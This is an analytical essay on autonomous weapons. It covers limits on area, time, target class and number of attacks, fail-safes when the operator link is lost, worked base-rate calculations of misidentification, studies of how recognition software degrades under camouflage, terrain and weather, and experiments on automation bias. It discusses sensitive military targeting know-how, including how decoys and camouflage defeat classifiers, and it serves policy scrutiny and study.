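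Crews can combine limits on class and place. They generally give air-defence systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and so mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Limits on target class can also depend on the surroundings. At sea, Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, while its land version, Centurion, fires only at incoming projectiles. SIPRI suggests this is because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land.

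Most targets don't fly toward the weapon, so designers have to write a target profile based on what the target looks like to a sensor. In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, describes two overlapping sets, the things a commander means to attack and the things that match the profile. Unintended engagements come from things that match the profile but that the commander doesn't mean to attack.

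Landmines are a simple example of a limit on target class. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, so children and sheep can set it off as well as soldiers. A typical anti-vehicle mine needs 150 kilograms, so far fewer things can trigger it. But Article 36 cites research at Loughborough University which found that a skipping child can press down with more than 150 kilograms, so that threshold doesn't completely separate vehicles from people.

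#### A heat signature and a learned image

Sensor-fuzed artillery rounds, such as SMArt 155 and BONUS, use a more elaborate profile. The gun crew fires the shell at a patch of ground where it expects enemy armour. The shell releases submunitions above that patch, and they search for objects whose heat and shape match an armoured vehicle's. A submunition that finds no match is designed to destroy itself. This is a limit on time, since it should prevent the submunition from exploding weeks later when a farmer picks it up. Treaty rules also limit how many submunitions such weapons may carry and require designers to restrict how long they stay active, according to Article 36.

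Matching a profile like this doesn't establish that an object is military. According to a legal commentary quoted by Article 36, it is not known what analysis has been done to compare these profiles with those of common civilian objects. Engineers could do that analysis by measuring the heat and shape of lorries, buses and tractors, then tell the commander which of them would match. The commander could then decide to use the rounds against a tank column in the desert but not on a road that civilians share.

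The Brimstone missile attacks only armoured vehicles, and its high-resolution radar images can reportedly identify buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets. Norway's Naval Strike Missile makes finer distinctions by comparing what it finds with a library of heat models and outlines of particular ships, which operators build from photographs. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of an accidental attack on a civilian ship at close to zero, but SIPRI reports no independent test of that claim.

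A learned image class is harder to examine, because nobody knows exactly which features trigger it. Article 36 points out that its false matches may look nothing like the target to a human. An engineer who listed the civilian objects that look like tanks could therefore miss others that the classifier would mistake for tanks. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a classifier that identified a 3-D printed turtle as a gun because of a pattern on its shell.

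A learned target class can still be more accurate on average than a simpler profile. A good image classifier, for example, may tell a tractor from a tank far more often than a heat sensor does. But a commander needs to know which objects the weapon will misidentify in the area where it will be used. The simpler profile makes that easier to find out, and it is the only one of the two that counts as a mission constraint.

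If a target profile fits a running engine too closely, the weapon may miss a tank that has been parked overnight. To detect more tanks, designers have to loosen the profile, but then more tractors will match it too.

#### Objects and people

A tank remains military equipment even when its crew is away, but a person can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and no fixed signature can reflect that change. A civilian can also look just like a fighter.

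SIPRI found three models of robotic sentry gun, two from South Korea and one from Israel. All three detected people mainly by heat and movement, and none could distinguish civilians from soldiers. One, the SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, which would help people who knew to raise their arms and were able to. The maker of another, the Super aEgis II, originally designed it to operate entirely by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. At the time of SIPRI's survey, the company said that all its customers used that mode.

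Some lawyers think that a sentry gun could lawfully fire by itself in a place with no civilians, such as the strip between North and South Korea. That would rely entirely on controlling the environment, and it would not protect a soldier trying to surrender. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons used against people probably need human supervision or approval in all circumstances, while those used against objects might not need it in a few. Article 36 and PAX would ban target profiles of people altogether, partly because of errors and partly because they object morally to killing someone because sensor readings matched a profile, even when the match is correct.

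#### Profiles of things to spare

Designers could also give a weapon a profile of things it must not attack. The usual example is a weapon that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance. This seems hard to object to, since an extra check can only prevent attacks that the firing rule would otherwise allow.

Article 36 objects to this design because a commander who trusts the weapon to avoid ambulances may use it on a street where they would otherwise have held back, which could increase the overall number of attacks. The law also presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. This design instead puts the burden on civilians to be recognisable, so an ambulance with mud over its markings would get no benefit.

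The organisation Article 36 says commanders should estimate the harm to civilians as if the extra check did not exist. This seems right to the extent that people can do it. It is less worried about simple cases, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

### Number of attacks

A cap on the number of attacks limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, which classifiers tend to do. If a classifier labels a certain model of tractor "tank", it will probably do the same for every tractor of that model in similar light, whereas a tired gunner who mistakes one tractor for a tank may look harder at the next. Ten tractors of that model parked at a farm could lead to ten attacks within minutes. With a cap of three, the weapon has to stop after the third attack, and someone can look at what it hit before authorising more.

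A weapon's hardware often limits how many attacks it can make. A Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so each one can carry out at most one mistaken attack. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each selects its own vehicle using laser and infrared sensors. A crew that releases one bomb can therefore cause as many as 40 attacks, any of which could be mistaken.

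A limit on the number of attacks also doesn't restrict the size of each explosion, since three bullets and three large bombs both count as three attacks. Boulanin and colleagues expect the user to know the type and number of munitions that a weapon can deliver.

Article 36 says that any general figure for the number of attacks would be somewhat arbitrary. It prefers the principle that the number should be one for which a commander can still make the required legal judgements. A cap can also lead to deaths on the side that sets it. For example, a gun that stops after three missiles cannot protect a ship that faces twelve. Caps make more sense for weapons that search for targets, because the usual result of one stopping early is a missed opportunity.

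### When the link to the operator is lost

The limits matter most when nobody can intervene. The original Harpy doesn't depend on a radio link, so jamming doesn't change its behaviour. According to SIPRI, some later Israeli loitering weapons have a supervised mode that lets the operator call off an attack until a few seconds before impact. Someone must choose in advance how the weapon will respond if that link fails.

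Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, returning to a set area and self-destructing among the possible fail-safes. The other option is to carry on within the limits, and all four options have drawbacks.

| Response to a lost link | What it achieves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on within the limits | Jamming does not end the mission | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |
| Stop attacking | No attacks happen without supervision | Whatever the weapon was defending is exposed |
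| Return to a set area | The force can recover the weapon | It needs navigation, and an armed weapon may fly over friendly troops |
| Self-destruct | No live weapon is left behind | The explosion or wreckage may hurt people below |

Israel's Trophy system, which shoots down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, shows how the choice depends on who is nearby. It has to react faster than a person could approve each shot. On a crewed vehicle, the people inside can switch it off. On an uncrewed one, it reportedly shuts down when the link to the operator fails. The vehicle is then easier to destroy, but nobody is inside, and people walking beside it are safer.

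The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons required a weapon that couldn't complete an engagement within the time its commander intended to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input", as CNAS quotes it. A weapon without a data link can't seek input, so it can only terminate the engagement. A link would have solved this problem for LOCAAS, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

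The right response to a lost link can also change during a flight. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon needs less supervision on the way to its target area than when it is armed and searching there. A design could therefore let the weapon keep flying without a link but not start searching. The design also needs a rule for slow links, because the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a command to abort could arrive after the explosion.

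### Who may change a limit?

Limits would offer little protection if the weapon could loosen them itself. Kayser and Pletsch propose that AI should be unable to change the area, duration or target types that the user has set. They also want target profiles to stay fixed during a mission unless a person approves a change. Article 36 suggests banning any profile that changes during use, because the commander judged the attack on the basis of the old profile and that judgement doesn't carry over to a new one. Both proposals would let people change profiles between missions.

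There is a good case for letting software tighten limits during a mission but not loosen them. With the position margin, for example, the code shrinks the permitted area as the position error grows. A ban on all automatic changes would forbid this adjustment, even though it can't permit an attack that the commander had ruled out. Expanding the area, adding a target type or raising the cap on attacks should require a new order from someone with the authority to give the original one. The weapon would also have to verify the order, since otherwise the enemy could send a fake one.

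According to Kayser and Pletsch, some weapons require the user to enter limits for each mission, while others offer several programmed modes. Entering limits makes the user think about the place and time of that mission. Choosing a mode is quicker, which matters on a ship under attack, but the mode may have been programmed for a different place.

### Why newer weapons loosen these limits

Older autonomous weapons such as Phalanx had several built-in limits. Kayser and Pletsch note that these weapons stayed in one position or close to their users, and attacked a simple class of target, projectiles in the sky. Users could see roughly where the weapon would apply force and could switch it off if the situation changed. Kayser and Pletsch find that newer technology weakens each of these conditions.

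Mobility weakens the limit on place. A gun on a base can only hit things within range of the base, whereas a drone can attack anywhere it can fly to. This makes it harder for the user to predict where and when an attack will happen, so the commander has to use software to set a limit that the gun's position provided automatically.

Complex target recognition weakens the limit on target class. Older weapons often had one type of target, but newer ones can carry a catalogue of many. Unless the user switches most of them off, the permitted class may include almost anything in the catalogue. Newer systems also combine data from several sensors, which can help confirm that an object is the right target but makes it harder to know what combination of readings will trigger an attack. Kayser and Pletsch suggest that users should be able to choose the target types for each mission, and that a treaty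 could prohibit complex combinations of sensor data in the targeting functions of autonomous weapons. Such a prohibition could still allow a separate radar check on size, which is easy to understand and can only block attacks.

Swarms, groups of drones that share data and divide up tasks, weaken limits on the number of attacks. If each drone is capped at one attack, a swarm of 30 could still make 30. A fault in one drone can also affect the behaviour of the others. Kayser and Pletsch want users to be able to cap both the size of the swarm and the number of targets it may attack. They would limit or prohibit swarms whose overall behaviour emerges from interactions between the drones, because nobody programmed that behaviour directly and it may be impossible to predict.

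A cap on the whole swarm requires the drones to keep a shared count of their attacks, and jamming could prevent this. If each drone counted only its own attacks, the swarm could exceed its cap. A safer method is to divide the cap before launch. With a cap of five, the commander would authorise five of the 30 drones to make one attack each, and the other 25 could only search. The limit would hold even if the drones lost contact, although some of the five might never find a target.

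Kayser and Pletsch's evidence is mostly about what companies were developing and advertising in 2023. They acknowledge that it is hard to verify how autonomous a weapon is, and that most swarms shown in public were remotely controlled or following a programmed route. They therefore explain how the limits could loosen, but don't measure how many more unintended engagements would result.

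## How far do these limits reduce attacks on the wrong target?

The effect of a limit depends on how many civilian and enemy vehicles are inside it, and on how often the classifier confuses the two. A worked example with made-up numbers shows how these factors combine.

A commander permits attacks on enemy armour in an area of 20 square kilometres, which holds 100 civilian vehicles and 5 enemy ones. The classifier flags 90% of the enemy vehicles as targets. It also flags 2% of the civilian vehicles by mistake. On average, that gives

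$$5 \times 0.90 = 4.5 \text{ correct flags} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 \times 0.02 = 2 \text{ wrong flags}.$$

About 69% of the classifier's flags are correct (4.5 of every 6.5). If the weapon attacked everything it flagged, almost a third of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles, even though the classifier correctly identifies 98% of civilian vehicles.

### The base rate

The gap between 98% and 69% comes from the base rate, the proportion of vehicles in the area that really are enemy vehicles. There are 20 civilian vehicles for every enemy one, so even a low error rate on civilian vehicles produces a lot of wrong flags. Suppose there are $E$ enemy and $C$ civilian vehicles, and the classifier flags a share $s$ of the first and $f$ of the second. Then

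$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{E}{C}.$$

The fraction $s/f$ describes the classifier and $E/C$ describes the place. Here they are 45 and 1/20, and multiplying them gives 2.25 correct flags for each wrong one. A commander can't retrain the classifier just before an attack, but can choose a place with fewer civilian vehicles per enemy vehicle.

Suppose reconnaissance finds all five enemy vehicles in one corner. The commander cuts the permitted area to 4 square kilometres, which contains 20 civilian vehicles. The position margin would shrink this area slightly further. The classifier still produces 4.5 correct flags but only 0.4 wrong ones, so 92% of its flags are correct.

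This improvement depends on accurate reconnaissance. If the enemy vehicles were spread evenly over the original area, the smaller area would contain only one. The classifier would then produce an average of 0.9 correct flags and 0.4 wrong ones, so the share of correct flags would return to 69%. The smaller area would still protect most of the civilian vehicles, because the weapon can't attack outside it, but each attack would be as likely to hit the wrong target as in the original area.

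Raising the confidence threshold changes $s/f$ instead. If a stricter threshold flagged only 70% of enemy vehicles and 0.5% of civilian ones, the original area would yield 3.5 correct flags and 0.5 wrong ones, so 88% of flags would be correct. The system would also miss one more enemy vehicle than before.

If the weapon operates in conditions unlike its training data and the false rate, $f$, rises from 2% to 10%, the share of correct flags falls to 31% in the large area and 69% in the small one. Using the smaller area still removes four fifths of the wrong flags. But a commander who expected 92% of flags in the small area to be correct may not find out about the drop until afterwards, because the fixed checks give no warning that the classifier has got worse.

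### Adding a cap and a human check

A cap of two attacks reduces the number of wrong attacks but doesn't change the share that are correct. If the weapon attacks flagged vehicles in random order, the average number of wrong attacks in the large area falls from 2 to about 0.6 at the 2% false rate, and from 10 to about 1.4 at the 10% rate. The cap therefore helps most when the classifier is doing badly, which is also when the commander is least likely to know. However, the weapon stops after hitting one or two enemy vehicles and leaves the others.

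A human check can increase the share of attacks that are on the right target. Suppose a person looks at every flag and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, which leaves 4.275 correct flags. If the person also rejects 80% of the wrong flags, 0.4 wrong flags remain and 91% of the approved attacks are on the right target. If the person rejects only 20% of them, 1.6 remain and the share is 73%.

| Area and false rate | Wrong flags | Right, no human check | Right, check rejects 80% of wrong flags | Right, check rejects 20% of wrong flags |
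|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km², 2% | 2 | 69% | 91% | 73% |
| 4 km², 2% | 0.4 | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| 20 km², 10% | 10 | 31% | 68% | 35% |
| 4 km², 10% | 2 | 69% | 91% | 73% |

In this example, a careful checker helps about as much as the smaller area, and a careless one improves the result by about four points or less. Experiments would have to measure how well people catch such errors. The table also assumes that the checker performs equally well in all four rows, which is doubtful if fog confused the classifier.

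### Errors that come together

The example so far assumes that each civilian vehicle has an independent 2% chance of being flagged. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistake on similar objects, as with the ten identical tractors parked at a farm.

A classifier might instead make only one kind of mistake, which is to flag every farm lorry of a particular model. If one area in twenty contains 40 of these lorries and the rest contain none, the average is still two wrong flags per area, but all the wrong flags occur in the areas with lorries. In each of those areas, the classifier produces 40 wrong flags alongside 4.5 correct ones, so only 10% are right. A trial in ten randomly chosen areas would have a 60% chance of including none of the lorries.

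The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. An average of two wrong flags describes reliability, but it is almost no help to a commander who needs to know how the weapon will perform at harvest time. In that situation, a cap of two attacks helps far more than its average effect suggests, because it reduces 40 possible wrong attacks to two.

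Correlated errors also undermine a common calculation, in which engineers multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose a weapon fires only if the classifier flags a vehicle in three successive video frames. If the three results were independent, the false rate would be

$$0.02^3 = 0.000008,$$

or eight in a million. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart show the same vehicle from the same side. If the classifier is wrong about the first, it will probably be wrong about the other two, and the true rate stays close to 2%.

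The same problem arises with a human check. The probability that both safeguards fail is

$$P(\text{classifier wrong}) \times P(\text{person approves, given that the classifier is wrong}).$$

The second term is the person's error rate on civilian vehicles that the classifier wrongly flags as targets, because those are the only civilian vehicles the person sees. The large area has two of them, which may well be the two that look most like tanks. If the person approves attacks on 80% of these, the large area has 1.6 wrong attacks. If the person's error rate on ordinary civilian vehicles were 5%, using that rate instead would give a product of 0.1%, or 0.1 wrong attacks in the large area, one-sixteenth as many.

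A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses, so a separate radar check of the target's size is more useful than a second look at the same picture.

### What a clean test record can establish

If a system wrongly flags none of 300 civilian vehicles in independent trials, its true error rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence (the $3/n$ rule), because a system with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}$). In the large area, a 1% rate would mean one wrong flag for every 4.5 correct ones, so about 18% of attacks could hit the wrong vehicle.

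For 99% of the vehicles it identifies as targets in the large area to be real targets, the classifier would need a false-positive rate below about 0.045%. Showing that with the same confidence would require testing it on around 6,600 independent civilian vehicles without a mistake. The small area would require about a fifth as many, so a tighter geographic limit also makes testing easier.

The trials need to be independent, and pictures of the same tractor are not, since the classifier will tend to treat them all alike. Three hundred pictures of ten tractors might therefore count as little more than ten trials. After ten trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 26%.

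### How recognition holds up in unfamiliar conditions

The rise from 2% to 10% in the example is invented, but recognition software does get worse when conditions change, often by a lot.

#### Radar pictures and the ground behind the vehicle

Some of the largest drops in accuracy occur with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a dataset of drone radar pictures covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. The best network identified 96.4% of the vehicles correctly when the training and test pictures came from the same mix of places. Accuracy fell to between 12.9% and 33.6% for ten networks trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes.

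Changing the viewing angle also lowered scores. Networks trained on pictures taken at 15 degrees below the horizontal scored at most 21.3% on pictures taken at 60 degrees. Changing the radar band had much less effect, and the best network still scored 89.2%. Some unfamiliar conditions therefore lower scores much more than others, and it isn't obvious in advance which ones. The flights took place in light wind and without rain, so these results don't cover stronger wind or rain.

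In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) investigated the effect of terrain on this dataset by training networks on three versions of the same pictures: complete, with the vehicle blanked out, and showing only a square around the vehicle.

| What the network saw | Score on familiar terrain | Score on new terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
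| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

On familiar terrain, a network could identify three quarters of the vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. On new terrain, including the background made the network less accurate.

This muddy-field problem isn't limited to civilian vehicles. Networks score about 99% on MSTAR, a standard set of radar pictures of ten types of vehicle, mostly military. Shaya blanked out the middle of each MSTAR picture, including the vehicle, and still got 73.3% accuracy. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, and scored 16.8% on new terrain in the civilian dataset. A network that recognises the terrain instead of the vehicle will still pass tests held on that terrain. Hughes, a legal researcher who has written on deep learning and target recognition, warns that such software can appear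 to work as intended when it doesn't.

The 96.4% may also be too high because the dataset's creators split the pictures into training and test sets at random. Shaya points out that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both sets.

Shaya also tested a training library with gaps. The network had pictures of 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but pictures of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten types correctly in 9.0% of test pictures, compared with 22.4% when it had pictures of every type only from 45 degrees away. It mistook 89.5% of the pictures of those ten types for one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to treat any vehicle seen from the test angle as one of the 30.

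That example shows errors occurring together. A military library might well cover tanks from every angle and local farm machinery from very few, and the same effect could then cause a weapon to mislabel farm machinery as tanks. Shaya describes the mistakes in the example as confident, but the published results count the labels and don't give confidence scores.

As a remedy, Shaya suggests comparing the sensor's angle with the nearest angle in the library for each possible type, and referring the picture to an analyst if the gap is large. Ordinary code could make this comparison using the aircraft's own instruments. A weapon's firing rule could include the same check, so that the weapon holds fire if the gap is large and no analyst is available.

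#### Ordinary cameras, camouflage and weather

Camera results also vary a lot from place to place. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose recognition model, with no extra training, on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The average of about 78% hides this variation. The second video was of poor quality, but with only three videos it is hard to be sure what caused the differences. Pictures from the same video are not independent tests, so the sample is statistically closer to three trials than to 289.

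Enemies also use camouflage, which the law of armed conflict allows. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well it finds and identifies vehicles, was 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most.

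Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a bit less than half of the loss. Even crude black bars drawn over the vehicles raised it to 62.6. But the best method overall lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9 for vehicles under multi-spectral camouflage, a material designed to fool several kinds of sensor. Training a detector on the camouflage that developers expect may not prepare it for other kinds.

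Camouflage mostly makes the classifier miss or misname real targets, which lowers the share of attacks that are on the right target. If camouflage cut the detection rate in the large area from 90% to 50%, there would be 2.5 correct flags and still 2 wrong ones, so only 56% of the flags would be correct. Decoys attract attacks to worthless objects, and several identical decoys could use up the whole cap on attacks.

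In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with simulated snow, rain or solid obstructions. Under snow and rain, one strong model's average accuracy across all levels of cover, from none to total, was about 61% of its accuracy on clear pictures. Under solid obstructions, it was about 79%. A tree can hide the back half of a tank and leave the front half intact, whereas snow damages the whole picture.

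They also trained one model further on military vehicles by adjusting only its final layer. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share of that accuracy it kept in snow fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it. Testing only on clear pictures would therefore have shown a gain of 32 points, when the gain in snow was about two. However, the snow was simulated with grey dots, and the average includes levels of cover far beyond most real weather.

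Detectors can also fail without any visible sign. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a paper by two authors at a high school, tested software that searches drone pictures for lost people. In one dataset, simulated rain made the three detectors miss at most 11% of the people they would otherwise have found. In severe simulated low light, they found nobody. In 300 real night pictures, only 2 of 759 people were found. A detector's output is the same when it misses everyone as when the ground is empty, so an officer who used such software at night to confirm that an area held no civilians would have been badly misled. A thermal camera would presumably do better.

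#### How much can these scores say about a weapon?

The scores can't directly replace the false rate in the worked example, because naming one of 40 types is much harder than separating tanks from everything else, and a weapon whose network mistakes one hatchback for another would still spare both. The military tests with cameras mostly measured whether the software could tell military vehicles from one another, and the large radar dataset contains only civilian vehicles. A commander most needs to know how often software takes civilian vehicles for military ones after conditions change, and none of these studies reports that.

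*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that detectors lose accuracy when the geography changes, but that existing test sets can't isolate the cause. New terrain usually also brings different light, vehicles and viewing angles.

The evidence supports the direction of the change in the example. The fivefold rise in the false rate is a guess, but it is a better guess than a commander's assumption that the system will score as well in a new place as it did in testing.

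### What no fixed limit can assess

For all the shares in the example, an attack counts as right if it hits an enemy vehicle. Some attacks on enemy vehicles are still wrong, but the firing rule would allow them.

Limits on place, time and target type can still permit an attack on a tank crew that is surrendering. If the crew stop, turn the gun away and climb out with their hands up, the tank is still in the permitted area during the permitted hour, and the classifier still correctly labels it a tank. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and on people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, provided they don't fight or try to escape. Injury is even harder to detect than surrender, because a crew lying wounded inside a tank may look from the air just like a crew waiting in ambush.

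Civilians can also arrive after the commander has drawn the area. Suppose a closed bridge diverts another 40 civilian vehicles through the small area, raising the total from 20 to 60. The number of wrong flags then rises from 0.4 to 1.2, and the share of correct flags drops from 92% to 79%. A short time window makes such a change less likely but provides no way to detect it. These figures also exclude people on foot. If a family is sheltering behind a tank, flagging the tank is still correct, but attacking it could be unlawful.

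Proportionality weighs the expected harm against the military advantage, and both can change within minutes. Destroying a tank that is about to fire on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank when it has no fuel or crew. No instrument measures military advantage, and Hughes doubts that deep learning could easily recognise it. The commander can weigh harm and advantage when setting the limits, but only using what they know or expect at that point.

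One reply is that commanders can use such weapons where there may be hardly any civilians to hit, such as on the open sea or inside the defended perimeter of a base, rather than in a valley full of traffic. If an area held five enemy vehicles and one civilian vehicle, then even with a false-positive rate of 10%, a system that averaged 4.5 correct flags would average only 0.1 wrong ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. New civilians seldom turn up in such places, there is little civilian harm to weigh, and a weapon aimed at incoming missiles doesn't have to recognise surrender. Among the critics, Hughes accepts that these algorithms could comply with targeting rules in very narrow circumstances, but he opposes their use in fully autonomous weapons unless they can understand context and explain their decisions. The ICRC likewise doubts that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully outside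 the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

The reply is convincing for a ship shooting at missiles. It is weaker for a weapon that attacks ships, since fishing boats and ferries use the sea too, and a warship's crew can surrender or end up in the water. A perimeter stays empty only as long as the fences and warnings keep people out, and people fleeing a battle may run towards the base. Armed forces already have rule-based weapons, such as Phalanx, for the easiest of these places. A classifier is most useful where simple rules can't separate targets from civilian traffic, which is also where these questions come up.

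## How well do people judge a target that a machine has proposed?

In the worked example, the human reviewer rejected either 80% or 20% of the wrong flags. Experiments give some idea of which figure is more realistic, though most of their participants were civilians.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, worked on a simple decision aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Tests showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation didn't necessarily improve the controllers' performance. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues then studied people planning missile strikes, who had to match missiles to missions. The researchers expected planners who were short of time to rely more on the software. Those planners did use it significantly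 more often, but there was no statistically significant shift in how they solved the problem.

Using a tool more when busy is automation bias only if people stop checking results that they should have checked. A count of calls to the software can't show whether they stopped. Researchers also need to know whether the advice was right.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper about people who search for information with chatbots, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones.

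| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Correct |

Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. A person who checks carefully can still mistake a tractor for a tank when the two look alike.

An accuracy score counts approving a wrong target and rejecting a real one as equal errors. Suppose a targeting aid proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are real. One reviewer approves them all. Another rejects 8 of the 10 wrong targets, but also 8 of the 90 real ones, and so makes 90 correct decisions (82 approvals and 8 rejections). Both reviewers score 90%, but the first approves ten attacks on wrong targets and the second approves two.

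Real experiments show the same thing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions both alone and with advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the advice. Doctors who had been right alone kept their answer against wrong advice only about 65% of the time, and those who had been wrong accepted correct advice about 64% of the time. Accuracy rose because the model gave the doctors more chances to fix a mistake than to make a new one.

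A person can also do worse than the machine alone. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, participants would have been right in only about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

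At those rates, a reviewer covering the large area in the worked example would approve 3.3 of the 4.5 correct flags and 1.2 of the 2 wrong ones. 73% of the attacks would then be on the right target, compared with 69% without a reviewer, but the commander would lose more than a quarter of the correctly flagged targets. The participants weren't looking at tanks, and a trained analyst might do much better.

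All these figures concern people who act on bad advice. People can also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who sees no civilians marked on a screen may assume there are none, and an experiment in which the machine always gives an answer won't detect this error.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a drone game to measure how far people would follow a machine's random recommendations.

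Each round worked as follows:

1. The participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four carried a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One picture came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It did so half the time each, regardless of the right answer.
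4. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The participant chose whether to fire a missile.

The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the game seriously. They also told participants that letting enemies escape would cost civilian lives, so never firing wasn't a safe choice. The robot said at the start that it could make mistakes. Nobody told the participants that its advice was random, and they never learned whether their answers were right.

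The first experiment had 135 participants, all undergraduates and most of them women. Some sat near a life-sized robot and others saw it projected on a screen, which made no difference to how often they followed it. The second experiment tested 423 American adults online and compared a humanoid robot with two machines that looked much less human.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
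| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

There were only two possible answers, so whenever a person and the robot disagreed, exactly one of them was right. In these disagreements, students would have been right about 72% of the time if they had always ignored the robot and about 28% if they had always obeyed it. Their actual accuracy was roughly midway between the two. The online adults' accuracy was much closer to what they would have achieved by always obeying.

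A humanlike appearance hardly mattered. In the second experiment, people still changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box. People changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent or had been less sure of their first answer. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and so gave no evidence that they were right. To someone approving a target, agreement with a machine can feel like two independent confirmations.

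Participants were less likely to change their minds when they had first identified civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to hold back. This would be reassuring when a system proposes attacks, but a real reviewer may not have formed an opinion about a vehicle before the software flags it.

The main weakness of the design is that participants had no evidence except their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. The picture stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted, but the symbol was gone. Someone who is unsure of their memory and thinks the robot's is better has a decent reason to defer. The mistake was to think so highly of the robot. Online participants, who had no record of its performance, rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

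The researchers also tuned the game so that people would feel uncertain but not lost. With a clearer picture, people would probably have changed fewer answers. The results show that uncertain people will often follow an untested machine when lives seem to be at stake, but they don't give an error rate that a commander could use.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

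After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random. The researchers said this adviser either had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. Participants could then switch answers. In the control condition, participants received no suggestion and their first answer was final.

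Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. The results fitted this pattern, with the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rising from 20% for people with the least AI background to 25% in the middle, then falling to 16% for those with the most. The background score combined knowledge of AI, experience of using it, and familiarity with it from the news and from other people.

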